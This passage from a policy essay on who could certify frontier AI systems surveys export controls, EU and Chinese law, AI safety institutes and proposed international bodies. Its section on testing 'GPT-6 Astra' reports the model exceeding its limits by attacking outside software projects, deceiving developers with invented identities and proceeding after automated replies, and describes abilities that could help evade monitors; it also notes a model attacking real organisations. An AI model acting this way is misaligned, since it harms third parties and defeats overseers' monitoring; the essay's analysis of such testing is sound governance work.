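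Many critics accept the need for some power of this kind. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees that companies shouldn't decide alone what risks society bears, but calls Washington's intervention an arbitrary form of licensing, imposed after the model was already in use. *What Should Be Done* complains about unwritten requirements but describes the security concerns as serious and legitimate. Its author was about to join OpenAI, which was waiting for its own model to go on general release.

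The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, is more worried about favouritism. It argues that under secret rules, a president could hold back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The government and Anthropic were already in dispute before the June order. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found that designation an unconstitutional abuse of power. The Defense Secretary celebrated the June order.

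None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but outsiders can't tell whether it was if the government publishes neither its standard nor its reasons. They would have similar doubts about a certificate issued that way, because officials could also approve an unsafe system to reward its maker.

### Other ways to give a government a veto

European and Chinese law both let officials stop a model, at different stages, and American legislators have several proposals before them.

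| Law or proposal | Power to stop a system | Who has to prove what | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control order, 2026 | Commerce can demand a licence with immediate effect | Officials cite national security and need not publish evidence | Any test of whether a system is safe enough |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission can have a general-purpose model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The Commission must show that the step is necessary and appropriate | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
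| China's generative AI rules | Regulators can refuse the filing that a public service needs | The developer must pass a security assessment first | Systems that the developer doesn't offer to the public |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency | The government must identify an imminent catastrophic risk | Lawful activity by the federal government |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court can block a model at the government's request | The government must show the court an imminent catastrophic risk | Serious risks that are uncertain or not imminent |

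The European Commission's powers under the AI Act took effect in August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model and, if necessary, have it withdrawn from the European market. A developer that refuses to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. That gives Europe the public legal basis and the right of appeal that the American order lacked. But the Act requires no approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale, and it mostly doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, so an American developer could run a defensive research system in-house without the Commission having any say.

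China does require approval before release. Lawfare reports that every public-facing service must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, and that more than 700 generative models had done so by the end of 2025. That volume suggests that prior review needn't stop an industry from growing. However, much of the assessment concerns what a model may say about politics, which reveals little about whether it has hidden aims. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that American vetting could go the same way, because a government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to safety.

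Anthropic has argued that the state should have a limited veto. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment found that it presented "unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October, contains a narrower veto. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

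A court hearing would have helped in June, because officials would have had to describe the evidence and a judge with no stake in the outcome would have ruled on it. But in practice the burden of proof would decide most such cases before anyone had looked at the system, because nobody can yet measure p closely for a system with wide access to other people's networks. If the government had to prove imminent catastrophe, it would nearly always lose, and the system would go ahead. If the developer had to prove safety instead, as Buhl and colleagues recommend for safety cases, the system would stay switched off.

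The burden of proof needn't be the same for every use. Making the government prove its case seems reasonable for an ordinary product, where the main dangers are overreach and lost business. That rule is much harder to defend when a developer wants to let its system into hospital networks or other developers' laboratories.

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Martijn Rasser (2026) of the Special Competitive Studies Project proposes an intermediate design, in which a new agency would conduct a mandatory review before release. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary order, which would lapse unless independent evaluators confirmed the danger and the agency issued a written finding within 30 days. Rasser also wants remedies short of a shutdown. A narrow weakness might require only a repair and closer monitoring, while a moderate one might require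 limits on who could use the model. Under such a law, Fable 5 might have stayed available with a stricter filter. Congress has not passed such a law, and Just Security argues that without a statute the president could not lawfully have made licensing compulsory in his June order, even if he had wanted to.

### The state as customer, promoter and competitor

A better law would not by itself make the government impartial. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The NSA was therefore expected to help classify models that its own staff were meant to use. A customer may want a system approved because it needs the system, or may threaten to refuse approval to get better terms. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about such terms.

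The government also promotes the industry. Lutnick presented his department's work on Fable 5 as strengthening "America's leadership in AI", which isn't a finding about safety. *What Should Be Done* warned that tight limits on releases could cause a panic in financial markets, because so much investment depends on expected demand for AI. An official deciding whether to refuse a certificate would know about that risk.

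Competition with other states is probably the most serious conflict of interest for a government certifying a defensive deployment, because a system that could disable dangerous foreign projects would also give its owner power over those countries. A government that wanted this power would have a reason to exaggerate the danger from rivals, as a company does, and it could classify the evidence. It might also block a system's sale while using the system itself. Just Security notes that under the June order, officials and a developer could agree to restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely.

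The United States has dealt with a similar conflict before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging private nuclear power and regulating its safety. In 1965 the commission chose not to publish an updated study of how many people the worst reactor accident could kill, and the papers came out only in 1973. In hearings that began in 1972, some of its own experts testified that its rules for cooling a reactor in an emergency were inadequate. By then both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate the two jobs. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, giving safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and reactor development and weapons to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

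The split helped less than its supporters might have hoped. The new regulator inherited many of the old commission's staff, and after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator's work. The regulator still did not license the government's weapons reactors, so the government went on judging the safety of the plants it most wanted to run. The exemptions for national security in the EU AI Act and for federal activity in the FRONTIER Act would have much the same effect. If a defence ministry deployed a system against foreign AI projects, the civilian regulator might have no authority over it.

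Defensive deployment raises a further problem that nuclear power did not. People blame a pure safety regulator for an accident at a plant it approved, but seldom for harm that its refusal allowed. Such a regulator would tend to reject even an AI system whose deployment would lower total risk. Congress would therefore have to go beyond the 1974 law by making the regulator answerable for harmful refusals as well as harmful approvals, and by giving it an estimate of the risk from rivals made by people who wouldn't gain from exaggerating that risk.

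### What no domestic reform can fix

If Congress did all this, the United States would have an independent regulator with a public standard, written reasons and a right of appeal, and its certificate would deserve far more trust than Lutnick's letters. But the certificate would bind only people and companies within reach of American law, and the regulator would answer only to American voters, who are a small fraction of the people at risk.

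The events of June show how differently a national government treats its own people and foreigners. The order classed foreigners as the danger, including Anthropic researchers who might have helped fix the fault. When Mythos 5 returned for defensive work, American organisations got it back first, while foreign partners waited for Anthropic to negotiate their access with US officials. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but the US government made the decisions to withdraw and restore the model.

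Rasser hopes that a transparent American process would persuade allies to recognise its verdicts, which would spare their companies a separate review in every country. Allies might well do so, since they already depend on American models and mostly can't evaluate them alone. But he concedes that many now see American export controls as unpredictable and increasingly as a weapon. Rivals would have even less reason to accept an American verdict. If the Chinese government certified a system as safe to use against dangerous American AI projects, few Americans would accept that verdict, however careful the assessment.

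A good regulator in every country wouldn't solve the problem either. Each would judge its own developers' systems and its country's rivals, and the most optimistic regulator would approve first, as the most optimistic developer does now. Someone in Lagos or Jakarta would bear the risk of every approval, with no vote on how much risk was acceptable and, in most cases, no court that would hear an objection.

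## What can AI safety institutes certify?

Britain and the United States each have a safety institute whose specialists test frontier models. Neither institute issues safety certificates, although their specialists would understand the evidence for one.

According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) exists to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its American counterpart also dates from 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that its work changed little, and that it still tests models mainly for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing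 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though its previous name is more familiar.

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | A government research body without regulatory powers | An office in the Commerce Department that no statute establishes |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
| Staff | More than three times CAISI's | Small, with strong technical skills |
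| Access before release | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Publication | Regular | No model assessments of its own since June 2026 |
| Power to refuse a release | None | None |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government or at the developers has to listen to CAISI. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before the export-control order of June 2026, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

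CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do without them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. NIST expects the results to lead to "voluntary product improvements".

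AISI works in much the same way, and its testing seems to help. In December 2025 its testers could still get round the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a general way to do so had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

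Institutes also know something about a developer's rivals, which the developer's own auditor usually doesn't. AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, and CAISI had agreements with all five major American developers by May 2026. An institute could therefore help estimate the risk from rivals as well as the risk from the system itself. It would still know little about secret foreign projects or models that a company never submits.

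### How AISI tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety framework, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave AISI access before the release and summarised the results in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model.

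AISI built a new test for Astra because models had recently attacked real open-source software projects. AISI gave Astra a hard hacking exercise that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in a setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nothing Astra did could reach a real person.

When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It wrote malicious code for a public project, invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it still attacked in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, some of which it had recognised as automated.

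In a second set of tests, Astra worked on safety research in a simulated AI company. AISI found no sabotage and very few refusals to help.

AISI also examined how easy Astra would be to monitor. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure might be inflated, because the model may have seen some of the problems in training. When told what its written reasoning should look like, Astra complied 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. Both abilities could help a model evade monitors.

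AISI cautioned that it had not tested whether Astra evades monitors, and it made "no claims about the overall monitorability of the model". It did not have time to finish testing Astra on longer tasks. Its alignment tests covered only a narrow range of bad behaviour, and Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, which may have affected what it did. Apollo Research, another outside tester, had only three days with the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way.

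OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient after a recommendation from its internal advisory group. In the card, OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor, but said it was confident in releasing the model because Astra respected security limits better than Sol. In a simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks, Astra triggered 34 serious warnings and Sol triggered 73.

On 28 September, 25 days after the release, AISI reported that Astra had attacked outside software projects in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. This and OpenAI's finding could both be correct, because OpenAI had simulated everyday programming and AISI had simulated a difficult hacking task. AISI's test is probably more relevant to anyone considering Astra for defensive security work, though its results would have been most useful before the release.

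The result would help the hospitals in the running example because it shows how much depends on clear instructions, but they could not tell from it whether Astra was safe enough. At a rate of 0.4%, a system would attack outsiders in 40 of every 10,000 repair jobs. The rate in ordinary repair work might be far lower, because AISI designed its exercise to tempt the model, or it might be higher, if the model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

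These tests also did not assess Astra for a particular defensive use. OpenAI offers vetted defenders a setting called Daybreak Blue, which relaxes some of the limits on security work. With it, Astra completed 92% of tasks that involved writing code to demonstrate a flaw, compared with 2.4% without it. A certificate for hospital work would have to cover the relaxed setting, the hospitals' networks and the monitors watching the model there.

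AISI could truthfully sign a narrower statement, such as that a named version of Astra attacked outsiders in 12% of runs under stated conditions. That statement would be a test report, and someone else would still have to judge whether the rate was acceptable.

### Testing by permission

An institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason not to offend the developers it tests. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed the incident described earlier, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations. AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic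 had never done this before.

Anthropic's exclusion of AISI was probably not a reprisal. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. But Anthropic could have excluded AISI for any reason, and AISI had no power to require access.

The developer's consent may not be enough either. On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released three more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports that the White House had asked both companies to keep them from AISI until American officials had finished their own tests. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports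 that he was confident this would continue, but conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any arrangement was.

Some evidence suggests that AISI has resisted the pressure. It published its unflattering result on Astra six days after OpenAI released two models that AISI had reportedly been unable to test. However, outsiders see only what an institute publishes, so they can't tell whether it softened or dropped other findings. AISI also has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, whose models it may need to criticise.

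CAISI has had more trouble with its own government than with developers. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. Burns had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while they implemented the president's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI had still not resumed publishing in November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent director and that officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money, but critics feared that officials would alter or suppress findings to please the industry.

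### Should an institute be able to say no?

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes requiring the most capable models to pass a review before public release. Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers could run the review. If CAISI ran it, a technical agency would decide under a standing law, instead of politicians deciding after a phone call about one model. Sexton wants the reviews to be as open as practicable and to draw on classified intelligence where relevant. The resulting decisions would expire, and officials could reverse them.

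The plan would close the gap between AISI's findings on Astra and OpenAI's decision to release it. But the reviewers would assess whether a model is safe to release to the public, and a developer can deploy a system defensively without releasing it. Sexton would also give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure the first access to new models. That makes sense against human hackers, because defenders need time to fix their software. But if defenders got a model before the review was complete, a misaligned system would reach the most sensitive networks first.

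A weaker version would make the test compulsory but leave the decision with the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines such a framework, under which a developer could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline. The commentary points out that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to meet its deadlines. An agency with $10 million a year would often miss them, so Sexton asks for at least $100 million.

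A draft of the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, move it out of NIST and put it in charge of licensing private verifiers, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A more modest bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its budget to $20 million. Some legislators have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department altogether, because a department whose main purpose is economic growth may not want to delay a profitable model.

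Sexton acknowledges the main objection to giving CAISI the decision, that a president could use the power against a disfavoured company. Lobbyists would also have more reason to influence an institute that can block a product worth billions than one that writes reports. But CAISI had no such power when the White House removed its director and stopped its publications, so staying advisory didn't keep it out of politics. A statute that protected the director from dismissal and required published reasons would probably help more.

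Giving institutes the power to refuse certification could make their testing worse. Developers now give institutes models without safeguards, partly because a bad result leads to repairs rather than a ban. If a bad result could stop a launch, a developer would have reason to share only what the law required and to dispute every finding. A law could compel access to the model, but it would be harder to make engineers mention odd behaviour that nobody had asked about. However, OpenAI has urged officials to preserve CAISI's power. A developer may prefer a technical gatekeeper to a political one, especially after the events of June.

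The Federation of American Scientists raises a different concern about the current executive order. If one body both writes the standard and checks models against it, nobody else with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. This concern would apply equally to CAISI as a gatekeeper. The federation suggests that government-funded research centres act as separate assessors.

Astra also shows why an institute forced to give a verdict might overstate its evidence. On 3 September AISI had one alarming result, one reassuring result and a set of unfinished tests. An honest reviewer would have asked for more time. On the same evidence, a law that required a pass would have kept Astra off the market, while a law with a deadline could have let OpenAI release it.

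### Do institutes accept one another's results?

Institutes from several countries and the European Union formed an international network in November 2024. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a joint exercise in July 2025, members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. They did this to improve testing methods and did not certify any model. When members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working out best practice, they still had open questions about how to measure AI systems.

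AISI and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research and access. That year they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In July 2026 they reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models in hacking ability. AISI published that assessment a month after officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its own assessments.

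This cooperation lets each institute check the other's methods but doesn't bind either to the other's results. In September, the US reportedly asked for its officials to test first, and AISI still wanted to run its own tests afterwards. AISI has also agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, which leaves each government free to draw its own conclusions.

AI safety institutes do not issue safety certificates, so they would have none to recognise even if they trusted each other completely. Their governments would first have to agree on a common limit on acceptable risk. China was not a founding member of the network, so a limit agreed only by the founding members would be set without one of the governments with the most reason to fear an American defensive deployment.

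## Could an international body certify for the whole world?

An international body could answer to people in every country, including those who would bear the risk of a deployment but have no vote where the developer is based. If it had access to all the leading projects, it could also judge the developer's system and rival systems by the same method. People with no stake in any of those systems would then estimate p and r₀.

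Karnofsky imagined an international body, the International AI Agency (IAIA), alongside Magma, his hypothetical company. IAIA would track the most advanced AI projects and act to censure or shut down dangerous ones. He left its legal form open. It might be a private non-profit, which could monitor only companies that agreed to be monitored, or an agency that governments set up by treaty.

IAIA relies mainly on informal legitimacy. It has attracted excellent experts and argues its recommendations well, and governments commonly follow them by default. Legislatures could strengthen IAIA by authorising officials in advance to act on its advice, and companies that rent out computing power could favour the developers it endorses.

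Karnofsky thought that if milder measures failed, IAIA might also recommend that governments suppress dangerous projects by cyberattack or the threat of military force. He could even imagine it advocating the use of a system with a real chance of causing a catastrophe, because others were about to deploy something worse. That would be a recommendation to deploy under the break-even rule, and he thought it should be a last resort.

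He assumed for the exercise that Magma and IAIA were good actors and trusted each other. A real agency would have to earn that trust through years of sound advice on smaller questions. Even then, a government whose own project the agency condemned would have the strongest reason to stop taking its advice.

### What existing bodies decide

People who want an international certifier usually point to an existing body, but none of the usual examples certifies that a particular machine is safe.

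The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium and compare the results with each country's records. The agency also publishes safety standards, but national regulators license the reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and none of them has to open its weapons programme to the agency's inspectors. An AI agency that made the same exemption might have no access to the most powerful American and Chinese projects.

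The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum standards for flying and audits how well governments enforce them, but it does not certify aircraft. An ICAO audit of the United States would have looked at the FAA's laws, staff and procedures, and probably not at the software behind the 737 MAX crashes. ICAO can't ground an airline, but governments act on what it finds. In 2015 it published a serious safety concern about Thailand's oversight of its airlines. That December the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from adding American routes.

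The UN Security Council can bind every member state and authorise force. Such a decision needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The UN Charter lets those five vote on coercive measures aimed at themselves, so the United States or China could block any measure against its own developers. The council could authorise an attack on a dangerous project in a country that no permanent member would protect, but the leading projects are not in such countries.

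### Certifying governments instead of systems

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions. Like ICAO, it would check whether a country's rules for civilian AI met international standards and whether the country enforced them. Members could refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling it AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contrasts this with an agency modelled on the IAEA, which would monitor the projects themselves, but treats the two as points on a spectrum.

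Jurisdictional certification requires relatively little of governments. They keep the power to approve systems, and foreign auditors mostly examine regulators, so developers risk exposing fewer secrets. A government protective of its sovereignty would probably accept this kind of international scheme first.

The plan wouldn't produce a single verdict for the world, however. Even if every country's regulator passed the plan's audit, the regulator most optimistic about a system's safety would still decide for everyone. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a defence ministry could deploy a system against foreign projects without breaking its standards.

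### Withholding chips

Belfield describes four institutions that would support one another. National regulators would require a risk assessment before a company trained one of the largest models, and might later have to approve its training and release. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that companies and governments followed them. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to a country that failed to meet those standards. The United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public–private project.

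The chip agreement is meant to give the agency the leverage that the NPT gives the IAEA. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a country that lost its supply couldn't rely on a stockpile for long. The supply is also easy to control because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

Critics of the comparison with nuclear power say that software is intangible, unlike uranium. Belfield replies that training a frontier model is a physical process that needs enormous data centres and as much electricity as a city. That is a good answer for training, but a finished system can run on far fewer chips than it took to train. An agency that counted chips might learn that Magma had built a powerful system, but not whether it was safe to use.

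Other critics object that governments agreed on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but don't agree on the danger from AI. Belfield expects testing to supply the evidence. Testing has produced alarming results since he wrote, but not yet a way to measure p, which an agreed limit on risk would require.

Belfield doubts that China would join at first, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely. Such an agency could make its members' regulation more consistent, but it would know least about the foreign projects that a defensive deployment is supposed to guard against. Its members might also own the joint project, which would give the agency much the same conflict of interest as a company that certifies its own system.

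### A halt until somebody can certify

Some researchers think nobody should certify a more powerful system yet. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They expect governments to need it for a global halt that would last, possibly for decades, until the field had "justified confidence" that progress could resume without catastrophic risk.

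*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from Yudkowsky's institute, contains a draft treaty that sets out how a halt could work. Members would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written, on-site approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and could use only methods on an approved list. Nobody could keep more than 16 top AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in one place outside a monitored facility.

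An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the treaty by consensus. A technical body led by a director-general would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

Scher and colleagues reject licensing as an alternative to a halt because, they argue, nobody knows how to align advanced AI, including regulators and international standards bodies. If they are right, an international certifier would be no better than a national one at judging a powerful system. It would have a stronger claim to decide how much risk people should bear, but it could not reliably tell whether a system was within that limit.

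A successful halt would also remove most of the reason for defensive deployment. In the running example, suppose a halt cut the risk from rivals from 10% to 1%, with secret projects accounting for the remaining 1%. If the defensive system reduced this remaining risk by the same proportion as before, to 0.6%, the break-even would fall from 4.3% to about 0.4%. The system that passed the better test would then be too dangerous to deploy, because its p of 2.2% would be more than five times the break-even.

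The treaty's exceptions could cover a defensive system. The technical body could allow training above the limit for safety evaluations, medical technology and other activities that the director-general considers safe, unless the United States or China objected. This is the closest any of the three plans comes to an international certificate for a particular system. But the article on exceptions sets no standard of evidence, so the two governments could approve a system because it suited them both.

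The proposal leaves the conditions for ending the halt open to negotiation. Its suggestions include a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the field's methods work, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. It acknowledges that the agreement might fail first. Leaders who suspected a secret project would then have to decide whether to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves. This is Karnofsky's deployment problem, with governments in Magma's position.

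| | Jurisdictional certification | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Draft treaty for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would certify | A country's regulation of civilian AI | A country's regulation, with checks on its largest projects | Medium-sized training runs, one at a time |
| Who votes | Open to negotiation; its models include ICAO, whose assembly gives each country one vote | Member governments, probably American allies at first | The United States and China, each with a veto |
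| Who inspects | International auditors inspect governments, which inspect developers | National regulators, and later the agency's own auditors | American and Chinese inspectors, a technical body and intelligence services |
| A country that stays out | May lose export markets and chips | Can't import many of the newest chips | Faces a chip embargo, sanctions and possibly sabotage |
| How it protects secrets | Auditors seldom need to see a model | Remote checks that hide what a chip is computing, and spot checks of random chips | Inspectors can't take data away, but the technical body gives everything it learns to the United States and China |

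### Could such a body be fast, fair and discreet?

The IAEA didn't agree on its model for full inspections until the early 1970s, at least thirteen years after its founding, and Magma may have only six months. Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes could take decades but argues that governments can build them in stages, beginning with the joint tests that safety institutes already run. The draft treaty also lets the director-general change its limits immediately for thirty days if waiting would be dangerous. These replies show that an agency could act quickly in a crisis, but only if governments had already founded it.

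The draft treaty leaves most of the world without a vote, since only about a fifth of humanity lives in the United States or China. Scher and colleagues answer that no agreement can work without both countries, that fewer decision-makers can respond faster, and that others could join the council later. Rivals with vetoes have one advantage as certifiers, because China would not want to overlook a fault in an American system. But the two could also trade approvals, each accepting the other's system at everyone else's risk. Each could also block a surprise inspection on its own territory, because the draft requires the council to approve such inspections by consensus.

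A great power can also misuse an international body from within. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Other countries would remember that if an AI agency asked to examine their laboratories.

Even honest inspectors would learn things developers want to keep secret. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Belfield would therefore let inspectors check only whether someone had tampered with the monitoring devices on randomly chosen chips. That limit would protect secrets well enough for an agency that only wanted to detect forbidden training runs.

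A certifier needs to see much more, including training records, internal incidents and perhaps the model itself. Karnofsky expected information about avoiding misalignment to overlap with information about building powerful AI, so an inspector who learned why Magma's system was safe might also learn much about how to build one. The draft treaty requires inspectors to read code and data on site or through secure channels, with a log of what they open. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks. These measures would deter someone who wanted to sell a secret, but they would be much less useful against a government that sent its own expert to learn it.

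Equal votes for every country raise a different problem, because Nauru, with about 12,000 people, would count as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. A catastrophe that killed everyone would threaten each person equally, which favours voting by population. Smaller disasters would threaten people unequally, and a country whose hospitals run old, unpatched software might suffer far more than one with strong defences. Rich countries would more readily accept votes in proportion to money, but that would give the most influence to the governments with the most to gain from deployment.

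Many poorer countries are more worried about being shut out of AI. In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, recalls that some developing countries suspected that safety rules would become another non-proliferation treaty and deny them a powerful technology. She thinks governments are now closer to a consensus on discussing safety. Belfield concedes that his chip agreement is open to the same complaint.

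His answer is to have the agency also spread the benefits of AI to its members, on the model of the IAEA. That would give poorer countries a reason to join, but it would also make one body responsible for both promoting a technology and guarding against its dangers. Congress ended that arrangement for American nuclear power in 1974. If the agency ever certified systems, it would need to keep that work separate from sharing them.

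The monitoring could help an authoritarian government because it tracks chips and the people who know how to use them. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence would otherwise be built, but someone who doubts this has less reason to accept the surveillance.

### Where the talks stood at the end of 2026

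No government has given an international body the power to certify AI systems, and the United States opposes creating one with similar power. On 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about safety risks from frontier AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and urged each country to regulate for its own people, as Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports.

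China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he also accused unnamed major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". Both positions suit the countries that hold them, because international limits would disadvantage the leader more than the country trying to catch up. Neither speech shows how China would respond to inspectors in its own laboratories.

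The heads of two American developers were more willing than their government. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, went further and called for frontier AI to be licensed, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

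Bengio co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is probably the closest existing body to Karnofsky's agency. Its experts come from every region, and its influence depends on whether governments respect its findings. But it assesses evidence about AI in general and has no role in approving systems. When the panel released its preliminary report in July, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A panel that holds that view could hardly certify a powerful new system as safe.

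The UN's political talks are at an earlier stage. Governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, and its chairs concluded that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of governance. A second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, before a review of the Global Digital Compact that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres, at a summit in Barbados in November, asked governments to agree by next year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible, independent oversight. The current American government is unlikely to accept oversight of its own developers, so the framework would have to begin without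 those developers or ask very little of them.

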